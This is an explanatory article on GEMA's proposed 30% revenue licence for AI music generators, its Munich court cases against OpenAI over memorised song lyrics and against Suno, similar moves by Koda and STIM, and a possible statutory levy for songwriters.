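GEMA wants AI companies to pay songwriters a share of what they earn from models trained on music. It also wants to collect a fee whenever somebody uses a generated song commercially. It published a licence on these terms in September 2024, then sued OpenAI over song lyrics in November and Suno over music in January 2025. Tobias Holzmüller, GEMA's chief executive, told DW that GEMA wanted to negotiate with Suno as an equal, which had not been possible so far, rather than get rid of the company.

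### The licence of September 2024

GEMA rejects a single payment for training data as far too little, given what AI companies could earn (GEMA's *AI and music* (2024)). GEMA's *Two components* describes what it wants:

- The provider of a music generator pays 30% of the net income from its model, including subscription fees. A provider with little or no income pays a minimum that depends on how much music the generator produces.
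- Songwriters also get a share when somebody uses generated music to earn money, for example as background music or on a streaming platform. This share must be at least what they would get for music written entirely by people.

Suppose a provider takes €10 million a year from German subscribers and spends €9 million on computers and staff. If "net income" means revenue after sales tax, the provider owes €3 million, which turns its €1 million profit into a €2 million loss. If it means profit, the provider owes only €300,000. GEMA does not define the term there, but it mentions subscription fees, which suggests revenue. If a café chain that pays €5,000 a year in songwriters' royalties switched to generated songs, it would still owe at least €5,000 under the second part of the licence.

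GEMA's 30% rate is high. Songwriters and publishers usually get about 10 to 15% of a streaming service's revenue, and a music generator also needs the record companies' permission to copy their recordings. GEMA justifies the rate by calling generative AI the most intensive way of using a song.

Any provider operating on the German market needs the licence, wherever it trained its model. GEMA does not specify whether the 30% applies to worldwide or only German income. The difference is large for Suno, which would owe $90 million a year if all of the $300 million in annual revenue it reported in February 2026 counted.

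Holzmüller says Suno's users generate about 7 million songs a day, of which around 75,000 end up on streaming services. He wants generated music to be expensive enough that it cannot undercut human musicians, and ideally as expensive as theirs. A 30% share would not come close to achieving this. A Suno subscriber who pays $10 for 500 songs pays two cents a song, and would pay about three cents if Suno raised its price to cover the whole share.

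The second part of the licence would have more effect, because the café chain would no longer save on royalties by choosing generated music, but its legal basis is weaker. GEMA cites recent studies to argue that generated music contains protectable elements of the songs used for training. This is true of some outputs, including six that the Munich judges heard. But a user who generates a disco track that resembles no particular song does not currently need GEMA's permission to play it.

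Forecasts that GEMA commissioned also suggest that the 30% would not make up for songwriters' losses. A study by the consultancy Goldmedia for GEMA and its French counterpart SACEM put the worldwide market for generative AI in music at just over $3 billion in 2028, 30% of which is about $900 million. The same study estimated that songwriters and publishers could lose €950 million in royalties that year in Germany and France alone, according to GEMA (2024). Such forecasts are very uncertain, and the organisations that commissioned these had an interest in the result.

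### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

GEMA's first lawsuit concerned nine German song lyrics in ChatGPT. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) lists them:

- "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach
- "Bochum" and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer
- "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey
- "Junge" by Jan Vetter
- "36 Grad" by Inga Humpe and three co-writers
- "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" by Rolf Zuckowski, who writes songs for children

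The defendants were two companies in the OpenAI group, one American and one Irish. They accepted that the training data of the two models at issue, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, had included the lyrics. They kept models on a server in Germany.

GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for a song's lyrics by title, and sometimes for the chorus or a particular verse. Without searching the web, ChatGPT produced altered but clearly recognisable versions of the lyrics.

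OpenAI said GEMA had provoked these answers, partly by setting up some of the chatbots as experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly. To show how easily a user can steer a chatbot, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a riddle of 13 tasks. The tasks included finding another word for "without breath", multiplying six by six, and naming the goalkeeper of Germany's 2014 World Cup team, Manuel Neuer. Together, the answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad".

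The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, because it took 13 clues to dictate a few lines, while GEMA's lawyers had given little more than a title. In their reasoning on memorisation, the judges did not discuss the instruction to act as an expert. That instruction probably makes little difference, because telling a chatbot that it knows the words to "Bochum" does not give it any of the words.

The court found that the models had memorised all nine texts, and it defined memorisation as the complete incorporation of the training data into the parameters. That definition fits the evidence poorly, since ChatGPT had changed the lyrics. GEMA blamed the changes on the random selection of words, while OpenAI said they showed that the chatbot was inventing text, not repeating it. In the Suno case, the judges required only that the weights contain part of a song, and that definition is easier to defend.

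Besides the text and data mining exception, OpenAI tried several other defences:

- It claimed the more generous exception for research organisations because its parent was a non-profit. LG München I answered that a research organisation with commercial aims must reinvest all its profits in research or have a public mandate, and OpenAI had claimed neither.
- It called the lyrics an insignificant accessory to a huge dataset. The judges said this exception applies only to something that accompanies another work, and OpenAI had not explained why the dataset should count as a work.
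- It argued that rightsholders who put lyrics online without restrictions had agreed to the usual uses, including AI training. The judges did not consider training a use that songwriters had to expect. They added that OpenAI itself described the reproduction of training texts as a "rare bug", and it is hard to see how anyone could have agreed to that.

The court also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for ChatGPT's answers. Those answers both copied the lyrics and made them available to the public, according to the court's press release, reproduced in PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025). GEMA later lost its making-available claim against Suno. The evidence probably explains much of the difference in outcome, because ChatGPT gave the lyrics in reply to a simple question, while Suno's generator might need the same prompt many times.

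The court dismissed one of GEMA's claims and ordered it to pay 20% of the costs. ChatGPT had credited the songwriters with texts it had altered, and GEMA argued that this violated their general right of personality, which in German law protects people against false attribution, among other things.

OpenAI must stop the infringements, disclose their extent and its revenue, and pay damages that the court has not yet set. The €4,620.70 that Thyagarajan reports as damages is for GEMA's legal fees before the lawsuit. The judges found OpenAI at least negligent because it had known about memorisation since 2021. They also refused its request for six months to comply.

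OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court (6 U 3662/25 e). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending there, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

### How GEMA built its test cases

GEMA says it brings test cases when it cannot reach an agreement with an AI company (GEMA). It chose famous songs for its cases against OpenAI and Suno. "Atemlos" appears in both, for its lyrics in the OpenAI case and its music in the Suno case. OpenAI complained that GEMA had deliberately picked a small part of its repertoire. GEMA did so for good reasons. Models are more likely to memorise hits, judges recognise them easily, and their writers can attract public attention. According to GEMA, Bach, Mey and Zuckowski were among those who supported the lawsuit against OpenAI.

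OpenAI also accused GEMA of abusing its rights by suing only to impose an unlawful licence model. It argued that a society with a legal duty to grant licences has no real interest in prohibiting anything. The judges replied that GEMA's legal tasks include enforcing its members' rights, and that it has an interest in stopping unlicensed use of the songs. Their reasoning is right, because a duty to grant licences has little effect if users don't need them.

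Publishing the licence before suing also helped GEMA in the Suno case, where its willingness to license counted in favour of the American injunction. The 30% rate may come up again if GEMA bases its damages on a reasonable licence fee, but it is weak evidence of what is reasonable because no large AI company is known to have paid it.

The same specialist copyright chamber heard both cases and reused much of its earlier reasoning in the second. The judges in the second case therefore already knew the technology and had largely accepted GEMA's view of the law. The shared reasoning also means that one appeal could damage both rulings. If the Higher Regional Court decides that memorised lyrics are not copies, the findings about the songs in Suno's weights will be hard to maintain, unless the Suno judgment is already final.

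The Suno case was much broader than GEMA's earlier case against OpenAI, which covered only acts in Germany and did not address how the training data was prepared. GEMA also sued Suno over offering the model and over copying in the United States, which the judges had to assess under American law. The evidence was harder to judge too, because unlike texts, which can be compared word by word, the similarity of two melodies is often a matter of opinion.

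In both cases GEMA signed special agreements with the songwriters. It signed the ones for the lyrics expressly "to avoid any legal uncertainties". This works for nine texts or six songs, but it would be a very slow way to secure the rights to a repertoire that belongs to two million people.

### What GEMA has done since the rulings

In its statement on the Suno ruling, GEMA said the court had confirmed that AI providers need GEMA's licences even under American copyright law, but the judges decided this only for the six songs.

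Kai Welp, GEMA's general counsel, called it astonishing that AI systems store large numbers of almost complete works, and said recent research suggests the full extent is much greater. He may be right about that, but the two lawsuits tested too few songs to show it. He also asked European lawmakers to prevent AI companies from moving to countries that do not respect copyright.

Neither Suno nor OpenAI appears to have announced a licence from GEMA by early December 2026, though Suno has agreements with Warner, BMG and Believe.

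GEMA and several partners have also launched PLAI by GEMA, a dataset of sound files and descriptions sold with the rights needed for AI training. It is meant for developers of tools that help musicians, for instance by analysing or transcribing a piece, and not for developers of music generators, which compete with GEMA's members. The market for these tools may be much smaller than the market for generators, but songwriters have less reason to object to them.

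### Koda's lawsuit and STIM's licence

The Danish collecting society Koda sued Suno on 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI ruling. The songs it cites include Aqua's "Barbie Girl", MØ's "Final Song" and Laid Back's "Sunshine Reggae" (Koda). According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued again*, Koda's accusations are similar to GEMA's, including stream-ripping from YouTube, and Koda also accuses Suno of scraping lyrics without permission.

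AI Musicpreneur reports that Koda filed the suit in Copenhagen City Court and immediately asked for it to be transferred to a higher court because it raises fundamental questions. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* lists the case as pending. The Munich ruling does not bind Danish judges, but they must apply the same EU directives to much the same facts. Koda cannot use the German venue rule that let GEMA sue over the training in America.

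The Swedish society STIM started with a licence instead of a lawsuit, announcing what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music in September 2025. GEMA had presented its own model a year earlier, but STIM already had a customer, the Stockholm start-up Songfox, whose users generate covers and new songs (CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*). AI companies pay STIM licence fees and a share of revenue.

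Desmarais (2025) writes that STIM signed the agreement on behalf of its 100,000 artists. RouteNote reports more cautiously that the licence covers only works whose creators have expressly agreed to take part, and that the pilot includes only a limited number of them. Asking for consent avoids disputes over whether STIM holds the rights. But it also keeps the catalogue small, and a developer of a general music generator would probably want far more music.

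### Whether members gave GEMA these rights

OpenAI argued that GEMA's ordinary contracts with songwriters were invalid because their terms were unclear, and that GEMA had not shown an unbroken chain of rights. As in the Suno case, the judges did not have to decide whether the ordinary contracts cover AI, because of the special agreements.

The scope of the rights that members have given GEMA matters much more for a licence than it did for the lawsuits, because a developer that pays 30% of its revenue wants to know that it may use the whole repertoire. In May 2022, GEMA's general assembly changed the standard contract so that GEMA could reserve its members' rights against text and data mining. The power to object on a songwriter's behalf does not by itself allow GEMA to sell a licence for her songs.

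If a court decided that the ordinary contracts do not cover AI, GEMA's assembly could vote for a clearer clause, though members who signed the old contract might dispute whether a vote can bind them. Many members seem to want GEMA to act. At the 2024 assembly, members worried about whether they would be paid fairly for AI training, and applauded when Holzmüller said he was very confident of reaching licence agreements in the coming years (GEMA).

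### How to divide the money

Nobody can say for certain how much "Rasputin" contributed to an AI-generated disco song. STIM requires its licensees to use technology that tracks outputs, and Songfox uses software from Sureel to trace each generated song to the works that influenced it. CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, says this makes the revenue "auditable in real time". An accountant can check that the payments match the software's figures, but checking the figures themselves would require retraining the model without the song in question.

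Without tracing, GEMA would need a rule of thumb for dividing the money. If it divided the €3 million from the earlier example equally among its 100,000 members, each would get €30, before deductions for costs or for foreign songwriters. If it divided the money in proportion to existing royalties, a song that earns one ten-thousandth of them would get €300, and most songs would get almost nothing.

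Collecting societies already accept such approximations, because nobody logs every song played in every bar. A rough division is also better for most songwriters than no payment. Martin Senftleben, the Amsterdam law professor, argues in favour of GEMA's lawsuits that composers do not have to be famous to join a collecting society, so its licences could bring money to far more people than a record company's deal.

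But these little-known members have the weakest legal claim. Models are less likely to memorise their songs, so the text and data mining exception may allow developers to train on them without a licence. GEMA is using the hits to demand payment for the whole repertoire. That is good for solidarity among songwriters, but an AI company can reasonably object to paying for songs it may be allowed to use for free.

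### Whether licences favour large companies

A percentage of revenue is easier for small developers to afford than a fixed fee. A start-up with €100,000 in revenue would owe €30,000, whereas a fixed fee of €3 million would put it out of business. The minimum royalty is a greater risk to them than the percentage, because a start-up that gives its music away to attract users would owe money for every song while earning nothing.

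Whatever the tariff, large companies also have an advantage because they can afford lawyers, wait years for an appeal and offer a record company shares or publicity as well as cash. A small developer that paid GEMA 30% of its revenue and the record companies at least as much would have at most 40% left for everything else.

Unlike a record company, a German collecting society cannot refuse to deal with a start-up, because it must license everyone on appropriate terms. If the two sides disagree only about the price, German law lets the user pay the undisputed part, deposit the rest and start using the music. This rule should help small developers most. GEMA also cannot make anyone pay 30% merely by publishing the figure, because an arbitration board and then the courts can review whether it is appropriate.

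### A statutory levy

The alternative is a law that makes AI companies pay whether or not they want a licence. Germany already has a similar system for private copying. People may copy music for themselves, and the makers and importers of devices and storage media pay a levy, which collecting societies distribute without anyone having to trace individual copies.

In the OpenAI ruling, the judges noted that German lawyers were discussing an exception for AI training combined with payment to authors, but said it was not the law. The legal scholar Daniel Gervais has proposed a new right to payment for human authors when AI platforms use their works. CIAM, an international council of music creators, supports the idea.

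The German government now wants a payment of this kind too, according to its response to an EU consultation on copyright. Schwarzkopp (2026), citing the news agency dpa, reports in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* that providers such as Suno, Udio and Google would pay when their systems generate content that competes with human works. Collecting societies would distribute the money, but only to rightsholders who let AI companies train on their works for free. Those who object could still negotiate their own licences.

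The levy scheme could be better for a little-known songwriter than the Munich ruling, because she would not have to prove that a model had memorised her song, and it would not matter where the developer trained the model. The writer of a famous song might prefer to object and negotiate. If many did, the scheme would lack the most valuable music, and everybody else would share the levy.

The proposal also departs from an old principle. A composer who learns from Boney M. and writes a competing disco song owes Frank Farian's heirs nothing unless she copies protected parts of his music. Holzmüller calls the comparison between AI training and human learning "completely ridiculous", because no person can take in millions of recordings in a fraction of a second. This difference in scale is a reason for lawmakers to consider a levy, but it does not show that a generated song that copies nobody infringes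 copyright under present law.

Under a levy, GEMA would have to divide the money, and somebody would have to decide which generated songs compete with human ones. The government warns that new rules could make AI models more expensive or harder to get in Europe. It also wants providers to prove that they comply with EU copyright law, wherever they trained their models. It wants to make it easier for rightsholders to object and to check whether a developer has respected the objection.

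Germany and 14 other member states have asked the European Commission to quickly propose a law on copyright and AI. The European Parliament and the member states would have to approve it, so a levy is unlikely to help songwriters soon.
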